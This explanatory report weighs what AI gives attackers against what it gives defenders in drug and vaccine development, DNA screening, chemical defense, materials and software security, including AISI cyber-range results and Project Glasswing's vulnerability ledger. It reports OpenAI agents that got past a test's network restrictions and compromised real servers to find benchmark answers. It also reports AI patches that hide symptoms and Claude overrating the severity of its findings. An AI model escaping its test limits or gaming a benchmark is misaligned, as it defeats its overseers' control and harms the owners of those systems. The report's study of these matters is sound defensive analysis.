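The biological uplift trials measured what attackers might gain from AI. Measuring what defenders have gained requires following individual discoveries from the computer to the people they could protect, because a drug or gas detector can protect people only if it leaves the laboratory. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, calls for at least as much attention to the solutions AI can offer as to the threats.

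### Proteins, antibodies and vaccines

Many drugs and vaccines are proteins or act on proteins. A protein is a long chain that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the chain. David Baker's group at the University of Washington designs new proteins for a chosen purpose. Baker and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

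Antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to bind to invaders, were harder to design. In 2025 the start-up Chai Discovery reported that about 16% of the antibodies its Chai-2 model designed from scratch bound to their targets in the laboratory, compared with typically less than 0.1% for earlier computer methods. In the same year, Baker's group and its collaborators reported designing proteins that protected mice from lethal doses of snake toxins, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used generative AI to design antibiotics that worked against drug-resistant infections in mice. These are advances in design, but a drug must also be safe in people, stable in storage and possible to manufacture.

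Vaccines have gone further. In 2022 South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine built on a protein particle from Baker's institute. The Institute for Protein Design's *First vaccine targeting SARS virus family enters human trials* (2026) describes it as the first computer-designed medicine to be approved by a regulator. The vaccine arrived about a year and a half after the first COVID-19 vaccines, when most South Koreans were already vaccinated, and the manufacturer soon paused production because few people wanted it.

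Its successor, GBP511, carries four pieces from three coronaviruses on one particle. It is meant to protect against the whole family that includes the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 and relatives that so far infect only bats. A trial in about 368 healthy adults in Australia began in January 2026, and the developers expect results by 2028.

SKYCovione and GBP511 use a computer-designed particle to display pieces of natural viruses. A British vaccine has the same aim, but its designed part is the antigen, the ingredient that the immune system learns to recognize. According to the University of Southampton's *Southampton helps trial new ‘universal vaccine’ technology* (2026), the designers used machine learning to combine features common to the whole virus family. The first trial, in 39 healthy volunteers, found the vaccine safe.

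AFP's *First AI-designed 'universal vaccine' tested in humans* (2026) reports that the vaccine had a "modest" effect on volunteers' immune systems. The trial measured immune responses and did not test whether the vaccine prevents disease, so the university's claim that it proves a new way of designing vaccines works is too strong. A larger Phase 2 trial comes next.

### One drug from start to finish

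Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, entered Phase 3 trials in September. Its developer used AI both to pick the protein to block and to design the molecule that blocks it. *AI Meets IPF* calls it the first drug developed this way to show promising results in a Phase 2a trial, a small early test of whether a treatment seems to work.

That trial involved 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 milliliters more air on average than at the start, according to Insilico Medicine. Patients on a placebo lost about 20 milliliters. But each group had only about 18 people, and the trial mainly tested safety, so the benefit could shrink or vanish in a larger trial.

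The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Clinical Research News that getting from nothing to a drug candidate has taken 9 to 18 months, and that "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." The company identified rentosertib's target at the end of 2019 and hopes the drug will be approved in September 2030, almost eleven years later. If the early stage took 18 months, it would be about a seventh of that time.

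Under the Phase 3 plan, recruiting all the patients should take about 26 months, until November 2028. Treating the last of them for a year and analyzing the data should take another 13 months, preparing the application 3, and the regulator's review 6. With about 50 hospitals and clinics taking part, each needs to enroll one patient every four months. Recruitment therefore accounts for more than half of the remaining wait, and it is an organizational problem that better molecules can't solve.

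Insilico Medicine's lead investigator expects the drug to be approved in three to four years if things go well. Half of people with the disease die within about two to four years of diagnosis, so the drug will come too late for many current patients even if it works.

Other AI-discovered drugs have had mixed results. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that they tend to do better than conventional drugs in Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but that this advantage may not last in later trials. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug never got past an early trial. Few AI-discovered drugs have reached human trials, so it is still uncertain whether AI finds better drugs or only finds candidates sooner. If it does find better drugs, the largest gain would come from fewer late failures, because trials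 take most of the money and time.

### Vaccines in an emergency

COVID-19 vaccines show how fast testing can go when governments treat it as urgent. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a design two days after the virus's genome was published in January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose in March, a trial with 30,000 people began in July, and the United States authorized the vaccine in December. AI played little part in the design, which was fast because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and a vaccine technology they could quickly adapt.

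Those eleven months included much less waiting than a normal trial program, because researchers overlapped the trial phases and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Design still took less than 1% of the time, so an AI system that produced the same design instantly would have brought the vaccine forward by two days.

The 100 Days Mission, which the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) proposed and the G7 governments endorsed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days after a new pandemic threat is recognized. In 2020 the US regulator wanted at least half of the volunteers to have two months of safety follow-up after their last dose, and Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart. The dosing interval and follow-up alone would take about 88 of the 100 days, even if every volunteer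 enrolled on the first day.

To meet the 100-day target, developers would therefore need to do much of the testing before an outbreak. One way is to take a prototype vaccine for each family of viruses through early trials, so that in an emergency they only have to adapt a product whose safety profile is already familiar to regulators. AI can help by designing vaccines that cover a whole family. CEPI has put about $65 million into GBP511 for this reason.

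The 100 days also begin only when someone recognizes the threat. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in existing disease-monitoring systems. Vaccines can also take a long time to reach people after authorization. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorizations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

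In ordinary medicine, then, the bottleneck for defenders is testing in people. In an emergency, production and distribution soon slow them as well. Attackers do not need a regulator's approval, but the weapons programs and the laboratory trial of novices suggest that practical work has held them back more than a shortage of designs. Faster design alone gives neither side a quick advantage. The danger for defenders is that AI may speed up an attacker's practical work more than it speeds up testing in people, regulatory approval and manufacturing.

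### Checking orders for DNA

Making a computer-designed protein usually requires DNA that encodes it, and many laboratories order that DNA from specialist companies. Most large suppliers check who is buying and screen orders for dangerous sequences. This defense works at the production step, where attackers have difficulties, and applies whether a person or an AI system designed the protein.

In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and several partners reported in *Science* that AI-designed proteins could escape the software that DNA suppliers used to screen orders. They had found the problem two years earlier and handled it like a software security flaw. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organizations and policymakers to test the screening programs and write patches. The patches made it much harder for AI-designed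 proteins to escape screening, and the researchers published only after suppliers around the world had adopted them.

They also restricted who can see the data. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, stores the material in tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most hazardous software. Researchers who want access must give their identity, employer and purpose, and an expert committee decides whether to approve them. Approved users sign agreements that include confidentiality terms. The nonprofit may release material once the risk has faded. Microsoft provided an endowment to fund the system indefinitely.

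Flu specialists had judged this kind of selective sharing impractical in 2012. The DNA case was easier in one respect, because a fairly small group of companies ran the screening programs and could install a fix themselves. Some experts Microsoft consulted still wanted full publication so that other scientists could repeat and extend the work. Tiered access only partly meets that objection, because a committee can be slow or turn away a legitimate scientist.

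Governments have since begun to require screening, which had been voluntary. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy the White House issued on November 5, 2026. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

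Because the policy works through federal funding, it does not cover privately funded buyers. Two bills in Congress would extend screening. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make DNA signed a June letter in favor of mandatory screening. Industries do not usually ask for regulation, but companies that screen carefully now compete with others that save money by not doing so. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

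AI developers can also help suppliers directly. Google DeepMind has built a prototype that puts a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. Suppliers could use the watermark to recognize AI designs in the orders they receive. The benefit will depend on how many developers adopt it.

### Chemical defense

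In the best-known AI result on chemical weapons, scientists at a drug company showed in 2022 that software for finding medicines could also propose toxic molecules. The work was done entirely on computers. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, has since studied how AI could help defenders. Fifteen experts from 14 countries worked on the question in 2025, and OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out their findings and 16 recommendations.

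Member states send declarations about their chemical industries to the OPCW. These go back decades and are in several languages. The experts want an AI system that converts the declarations into searchable records and flags inconsistencies between them, with a person approving each record. They also see uses for AI in planning inspections from satellite images and in training inspectors through simulated accidents and visits.

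Detection is closer to ordinary research. Instruments identify a chemical by its spectrum, a distinctive pattern, and AI can pick out a faint pattern in a noisy sample or combine readings from several sensors. The experts think specialized models could make detection faster and more sensitive, including from drones, but they want independent laboratories to check developers' claims. In a 2025 OPCW research challenge, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory worked on AI that compares the chemical signatures of samples. Such comparisons can help investigators link an attack to its source, which may deter a government that would otherwise expect to escape blame.

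Nearly all of this is still a proposal or a research project. The OPCW would first have to set up secure computers and hire data scientists and software engineers, whom the experts call critical. Better analysis also can't get inspectors into a site that a government keeps closed. In Syria, AI might have given inspectors stronger grounds to doubt the government's declaration, but not access to the munitions the government had left out of it.

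Antidotes are even harder to test than other medicines, because it is unethical to poison volunteers to see whether a treatment saves them. A 2002 rule lets the US Food and Drug Administration approve such drugs using evidence from animals that they work and safety data from people. Developers must still run careful animal studies, and someone must then buy the antidote and store it near the people who may need it. Most antidotes have no commercial market, so governments decide how much of this work gets done.

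Chemists are also looking for better protective materials. Researchers hope to use metal-organic frameworks, crystals with tiny pores that can trap particular gases, in masks, filters and clothing. Their inventors won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to OPCW (2024), the organization's science advisers have heard briefings on these frameworks and on laboratory automation.

The OPCW's experts also write that AI could reduce the time and expertise needed to design harmful chemicals, and that automated laboratories could change the signs inspectors use to recognize weapons work. They recommend that the OPCW monitor these laboratories, talk to the companies that sell AI chemistry tools, and give governments a list of warning signs. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) likewise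 expect AI to improve detection and crisis response, and to help states and other groups develop more sophisticated weapons. Neither group estimates which effect is larger.

The bottleneck for chemical defenders now comes after design, in validating detectors, testing antidotes, and paying for both. Verification also depends on the cooperation of the governments under inspection. The history of chemical weapons suggests that attackers have rarely been held back by not knowing of a toxic chemical. They are now held back by controls on materials and the work of production, which new designs do not remove. AI therefore seems to offer more to defenders than to attackers in this field, but defenders have so far used little of what it offers.

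### Millions of crystals

Materials science has the largest reported numbers of AI discoveries and the sharpest dispute over what those numbers mean. In November 2023, Google DeepMind published the results of GNoME, an AI system that predicts whether a crystal would be stable, that is, would not break down into other compounds. GNoME proposed 2.2 million new crystals and marked about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the proposed crystals.

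On the same day, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, in which robots mix powders, heat them and analyze the product while AI chooses what to try next. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The two papers suggested that AI could propose new materials and make them.

A group of chemists that included Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton soon reanalyzed the A-Lab's data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of its successes were probably known compounds. The disagreement is about how the atoms are arranged. Prediction programs usually model a crystal as perfectly ordered, with each kind of atom in its own fixed positions. In many real crystals, two kinds of atom share the same positions at random. A program can therefore list an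 ordered version of a known disordered compound as new, and a quick automated analysis may not reveal the difference.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied that the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and conceded that a person could analyze the samples more carefully. His reply is a fair defense of the robots, but it doesn't justify the paper's count of new materials.

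Two other chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined a sample of GNoME's proposals and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and others contained rare radioactive elements that no manufacturer would use. Similar doubts arose in 2025 about MatterGen, a Microsoft system that designs materials with requested properties. Its designers made one of the proposed materials and measured a stiffness within 20% of the target, but a critic then argued that the compound was already known.

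The evidence that AI makes scientists more productive is also weak. A widely cited 2024 paper reported that AI helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

Some searches have led to working devices. Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory screened more than 32 million candidate materials by computer in about 80 hours and chose 18 for closer study. Chemists made one of them and used it in a battery that needs up to 70% less lithium. The battery was working as a prototype within nine months, but that does not show that the material will last for years or that a factory can make it cheaply. New materials commonly take ten to twenty years to reach the market. For example, chemists developed a key ingredient of the lithium-ion battery in 1980, and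 Sony sold the first such battery in 1991.

Robotic laboratories can shorten part of this delay by making and testing samples day and night. They can also record failures that people seldom publish. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open one in Britain. The OPCW's experts found that such laboratories are still mostly in advanced research settings, though commercial versions are spreading. A company that rents out a robotic laboratory could screen its customers, as DNA suppliers do, which would make shared laboratories easier to supervise than privately owned ones.

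Production and testing, rather than design, are therefore the bottleneck in materials science. They slow both attackers and defenders, because a state that wants a better weapon component must also make it reliably and in quantity. Most new materials go into other products, such as sensors, filters or batteries, and which side benefits depends on who builds those products and for what purpose. Civilian manufacturers pay for most of this development, so the benefits mostly reach ordinary users, and protective equipment often improves as a by-product.

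### How long each result took to reach people

| Result | Discovery or design | Time until use | What took longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | 2 days | About 11 months | Human trials |
| Rentosertib | 9 to 18 months at the company's usual pace | Almost 11 years, if approved in 2030 | Human trials |
| DNA-screening patches | About 10 months | Less than 2 years | Testing and coordination |
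| Low-lithium battery material | About 80 hours of computing | No product yet | Testing and production |

Only the vaccine and the screening patches have reached users, and both had unusual advantages. Governments paid for the vaccine's trials and factories at the same time, accepting that some of the money might be wasted. The screening patches were software, so they didn't need a regulator, a factory or patients, and the companies that had to install them already wanted them.

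Nobody publishes comparable times for attackers. The balance depends most on whether defenders can finish the slow steps before an attack. A detector, a stockpiled antidote or a vaccine for a whole virus family can go through years of testing and still be ready when needed, but trials of a vaccine against one new virus can't start until the virus appears. AI makes it cheaper to design many products that can be tested early, but someone must still pay for the tests when there is no outbreak and no market. The SKYCovione vaccine was approved, but its manufacturer found too few customers.

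## Tests of AI at attacking and repairing software

A computer can check within minutes whether an attack on a program works or whether a repair stops it, while a new drug or battery material needs years of testing. An attempt typically costs tens or hundreds of dollars and harms no one. Researchers can also ask one AI system to exploit a flaw and another to remove the same flaw without breaking the program, so these tests can measure both attack and defense, unlike the biological uplift trials.

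*BountyBench* (2025) tested AI agents on 25 real software systems with 40 flaws whose finders had earned rewards. The agents were good at exploiting and patching these flaws but struggled to detect new ones.

Published flaws are imperfect test material because a model may have read about them and their fixes during training. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) therefore includes flaws that its authors had reported privately and that had no public fix when the test was run. It also adds a second round, in which attackers try to defeat the defenders' repairs. The test measures what AI can do alone, not how much it helps a person.

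### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of AI as a defender is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK*, a review of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), 42 teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist had built a system that searched software for flaws and wrote patches without human help.

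The organizers planted 63 flaws in widely used open-source programs. They based most of them on old flaws but wrote them from scratch, so that no AI model could have learned the answers in training. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models. Teams earned up to six points for a patch and up to two for proving that a flaw existed. They earned less for late answers and lost points if they submitted many wrong ones.

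Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Some accounts give lower scores for the final, 77% and 61%, because they use DARPA's original count of 70 planted flaws, which it later corrected.

Between them, the teams therefore patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found. They patched a smaller share of the flaws that nobody had planted: 12 of 25, or 48%, according to Zhang, Park and colleagues. (DARPA's announcement soon after the final gave 11 of 18.) In the version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model with incomplete patching, defenders eventually benefit from easier discovery only if they patch more than half of what they find. The teams exceeded that threshold for planted flaws and fell just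 short of it for unplanted ones on Zhang, Park and colleagues' count, though 25 flaws from one week are too few to be conclusive.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. According to *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a set of DARPA slides published by the finalist Trail of Bits, a task could be proving that a flaw existed, patching it, judging a bug report or linking such results together. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That figure includes much duplicated work, since all seven teams searched the same programs, but excludes the cost of building the systems.

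Reliability affected the ranking more than skill did. Three of the seven systems had severe breakdowns, and Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run without failing. A hospital or a volunteer maintainer would have trouble running tools this fragile.

### Does the patch remove the flaw?

A patch can pass the usual automatic checks and still be wrong. These checks confirm that the patched program still runs, that the original attack no longer works and that the program passes its ordinary tests. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and to a simple patching agent taken from the winning team's system. Both used AI models from 2025. Experts read every patch that passed the checks and rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the simple agent's.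 Some rejected patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause, and some fixed only part of the problem. Others changed what the program did, including one that made an image program produce the wrong colors along edges.

The two highest-ranked finalists did better, with about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Before submitting a patch, the more accurate teams tended to test it against several attacks or have an AI model review it.

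Other studies also find that AI models are better at keeping a program working than at making it safe. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), 24.8% of AI-written security patches were fully correct. Another 10.3% kept the program working but left it insecure, and these are the most dangerous because they look finished. The 24.8% rate is still an improvement on earlier results. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites earlier research in which the best automated tools produced a testable patch for about 20% of real flaws, and about 44% of those patches worked, for an overall success rate of about 9%.

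AI can also add vulnerabilities while fixing other problems. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a comparison across more than 20,000 software problems, in which the model Llama 3.3, working alone, introduced about nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and current models may introduce far fewer.

In most of these studies, the AI was told where the flaw was. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with 250 tasks in eight programming languages. The AI gets a whole program and a description of the threats to that program, but is not told what kind of flaw it contains, where the flaw is or how many places need fixing. A patch must block the attack and keep the program working. No single agent was best for every language and kind of flaw, and agents with similar first-attempt scores differed widely in cost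 and in how much they gained from trying again. A defender may therefore need several AI systems and several attempts.

A defender must also succeed more consistently than an attacker, who may need only one unrepaired flaw. If an AI system correctly repairs each flaw 80% of the time and the repairs are independent, it has only about an 11% chance of repairing all the flaws in a program that has ten.

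### Simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well advanced AI models can attack by having them try to break into simulated networks, called "cyber ranges", without help. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 14 hours.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models with the same computing budget. A model from August 2024 completed 1.7 attack steps on average, and one from February 2026 completed 9.8. Increasing the budget tenfold improved scores by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model.

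Models began finishing the whole range in April 2026, and the first model to finish it was soon followed by a newer version with twice its success rate, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. Earlier models had averaged at most 1.4 of its seven steps.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger controls. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no way in that the builders had deliberately left. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that models solved it the first time AISI used it.

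| Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

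A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI tested all the models on Zero Energy without the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results.

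Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched the network or responded to the attack. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. However, AISI calls the results a lower bound, since a bigger budget or a skilled human partner could improve them.

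Tests on real products are harder. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

The attack scores are for models from late 2026, while most of the repair scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. Comparing them would make attackers look further ahead than they are. The published scores do show that both abilities have improved quickly, and that a successful attack is easier to confirm than a complete repair.

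### Proving that software is correct

Testing a program can reveal flaws, but it can't show that none remain, because nobody can try every possible input. Formal verification can rule out whole categories of flaw. A programmer first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Someone writes a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input, and a small, trusted program checks each step. The checker rejects a faulty proof whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

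In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. They found serious errors in every ordinary compiler they examined, but none in the verified parts of a compiler called CompCert after about six years of processor time spent testing it.

Formal verification has remained rare because it takes so much work. In 2009, researchers finished a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof covered some 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools and methods. Commercial software can have millions of lines and changes every week, and each change may require a new proof.

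AI is reducing the expert work needed to write programs with proofs of correctness. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave AI models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language in which software fills in much of the proof automatically, 44% in Verus, and 27% in Lean, which is also widely used for proofs in mathematics. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The programs were mostly small, and these tests did not measure cost. However, experts' time was the main expense, and an AI system that writes the proof without help saves most of that time.

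Formal verification could change the balance between attackers and defenders more durably than patching, because a proof rules out every flaw of the kind it covers, while a patch removes one flaw and may leave others for a stronger AI system to find. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) recommend developing such provable defenses in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. They expect AI to help attackers more in the short term, but think coordinated effort could eventually tip the balance toward defenders.

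A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. For example, if a specification requires a sorting program to return a list in order but doesn't require the list to contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list would meet it. Even if AI could write the proofs, people would still have to decide what a program should do. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, predicted in December 2025 that writing correct specifications would then become the main difficulty.

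Proofs also depend on assumptions about everything around the program. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems and traced them to such assumptions. Old systems are a larger problem, because many have no specification, and some organizations no longer have the source code or can't replace the machines it runs on. A proof also doesn't stop an attacker from logging in with a password that an employee gave away, since the program is still working as specified.

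### From tests to live networks

If a model breaks into a simulated network in 30% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. On a passive network, a failed attempt uses only computing time. On a live network, it may alert a security team, which can block the attacker's route before the next attempt. Existing tests don't measure how often this would happen. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that tests on passive, vulnerable systems may soon be too easy to show differences between models, and recommends adding active defenders.

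The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders on live networks can't use AI in the same way attackers can, though they can still do much with it.

Simulations can also understate what AI systems will do outside them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working with reduced safeguards got past the network restrictions on a test and compromised servers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a benchmark, according to *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*. Because the agents compromised real systems, the absence of defenders in AISI's ranges is not enough reason to dismiss the scores.

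Repair tests leave out the steps needed to get a patch to users. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a patch counted once the judges accepted it, but in practice a maintainer has to review and release it, and users have to install it. After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams up to $200,000 each to use their systems on important real software and work with the people who maintain it. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

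## The record since AI began finding software and cryptographic flaws at scale

In April 2026, Anthropic began a project that has since reported thousands of flaws in real software. Its public records show what happens to a flaw after an AI system finds it. That autumn, AI systems helped find weaknesses in encryption, which are harder to repair than software flaws.

### Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead of releasing it generally, Anthropic gave it to selected defenders so they could fix important software before attackers had anything as capable. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that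 build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

Mythos Preview had already found flaws that people had missed for decades. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers have patched both. The second case gives some support to Lohn and Jackson's worry that more creative tools will keep finding new flaws. AI can probably find more flaws than the testing tools suggested, so defenders have more searching to do before the supply runs out.

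Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about six weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 22, 2026. In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations from 15 countries, CyberScoop reported. In October, Anthropic moved the participants into a broader program with several tiers of access.

### Partners' answers and the public ledger

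News reports about Glasswing often mix up two sets of numbers. In October, Anthropic announced that the project had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That number comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Separately, Anthropic has searched open-source software itself and verified about 5,500 more flaws between April and October. It records these in a public ledger.

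Outsiders can't tell how many of the 129,000 flaws discovered in the survey still exist. The announced figure counts only discoveries, and the ledger, which lists a few hundred repairs, doesn't cover what partners find in their own products. The gap between the two numbers therefore doesn't show that defenders fix almost nothing.

Some partners have published their own results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as in an earlier version it had checked with an older Anthropic model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. In three weeks, companies that used a publicly available Anthropic model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws. By then, maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported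 to them. Anthropic says this difference is mainly because companies can repair their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

These examples suggest that the partners have fixed a larger share of their flaws than the ledger implies, though companies chose which examples to discuss. The open-source figures are smaller, but outsiders can examine them.

### The dispute over the ledger

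For each flaw it finds and has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a string of characters computed from the details. The string reveals nothing about the flaw, but anyone can check that it matches the details once they are public. The details appear when the disclosure window closes, usually 90 days after the report or about 45 days after a patch.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, has tracked Glasswing since it began. In November its researcher Patrick Garrity called the results so far "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic (2026) summarizes the same work more favorably on its dashboard.

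| Measure | VulnCheck, November 9 | Anthropic, November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 37,966 | 37,966 candidates, most of them unchecked |
| Repaired | 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 629 patched by maintainers |
| Passed on | 7,349 "made public" | 5,087 reported to the maintainers of 680 projects |
| Valid | Questions the 94.2% rate | 94.2% of the 6,376 that outside firms checked |
| Published flaws | 442 credited to Anthropic, two of them exploited | 733 identifiers, though one flaw can have two |

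Anthropic's higher number of repairs is probably more accurate. It includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whereas VulnCheck's 217 includes only ledger entries marked "fixed". Those entries may be out of date because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches. VulnCheck also found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which suggests that 217 is too low, since maintainers usually publish a flaw when they have a patch for it.

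The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck reports that repairs rose by only 15 between early September and November, while findings rose by nearly 12,000. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September, so by Anthropic's count repairs rose by 208, or about half. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which passed the first figures to a mailing list for open-source security. By November they had patched 12%.

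Most of the 7,349 entries counted as "made public" show only the string of characters and a few labels, not what the flaw is or which program contains it.

VulnCheck's criticism of the 94.2% rate is stronger. Outside security firms had checked only about 17% of the findings, so the rate does not cover the rest. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "valid" findings also include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, so a valid finding may give a maintainer nothing useful to do.

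The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. They had not finished assessing the other nine. Many of Anthropic's reports now go to maintainers without an outside check, so curl's experience may reflect those reports more than the checked ones. One project is a small sample, though *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a similar episode at curl in May, when five findings that Anthropic had called confirmed turned out to contain one minor vulnerability.

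Claude also tends to overrate the severity of its findings. Among those that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer who sorted reports by Claude's ratings would have nearly all of them at the top of the list.

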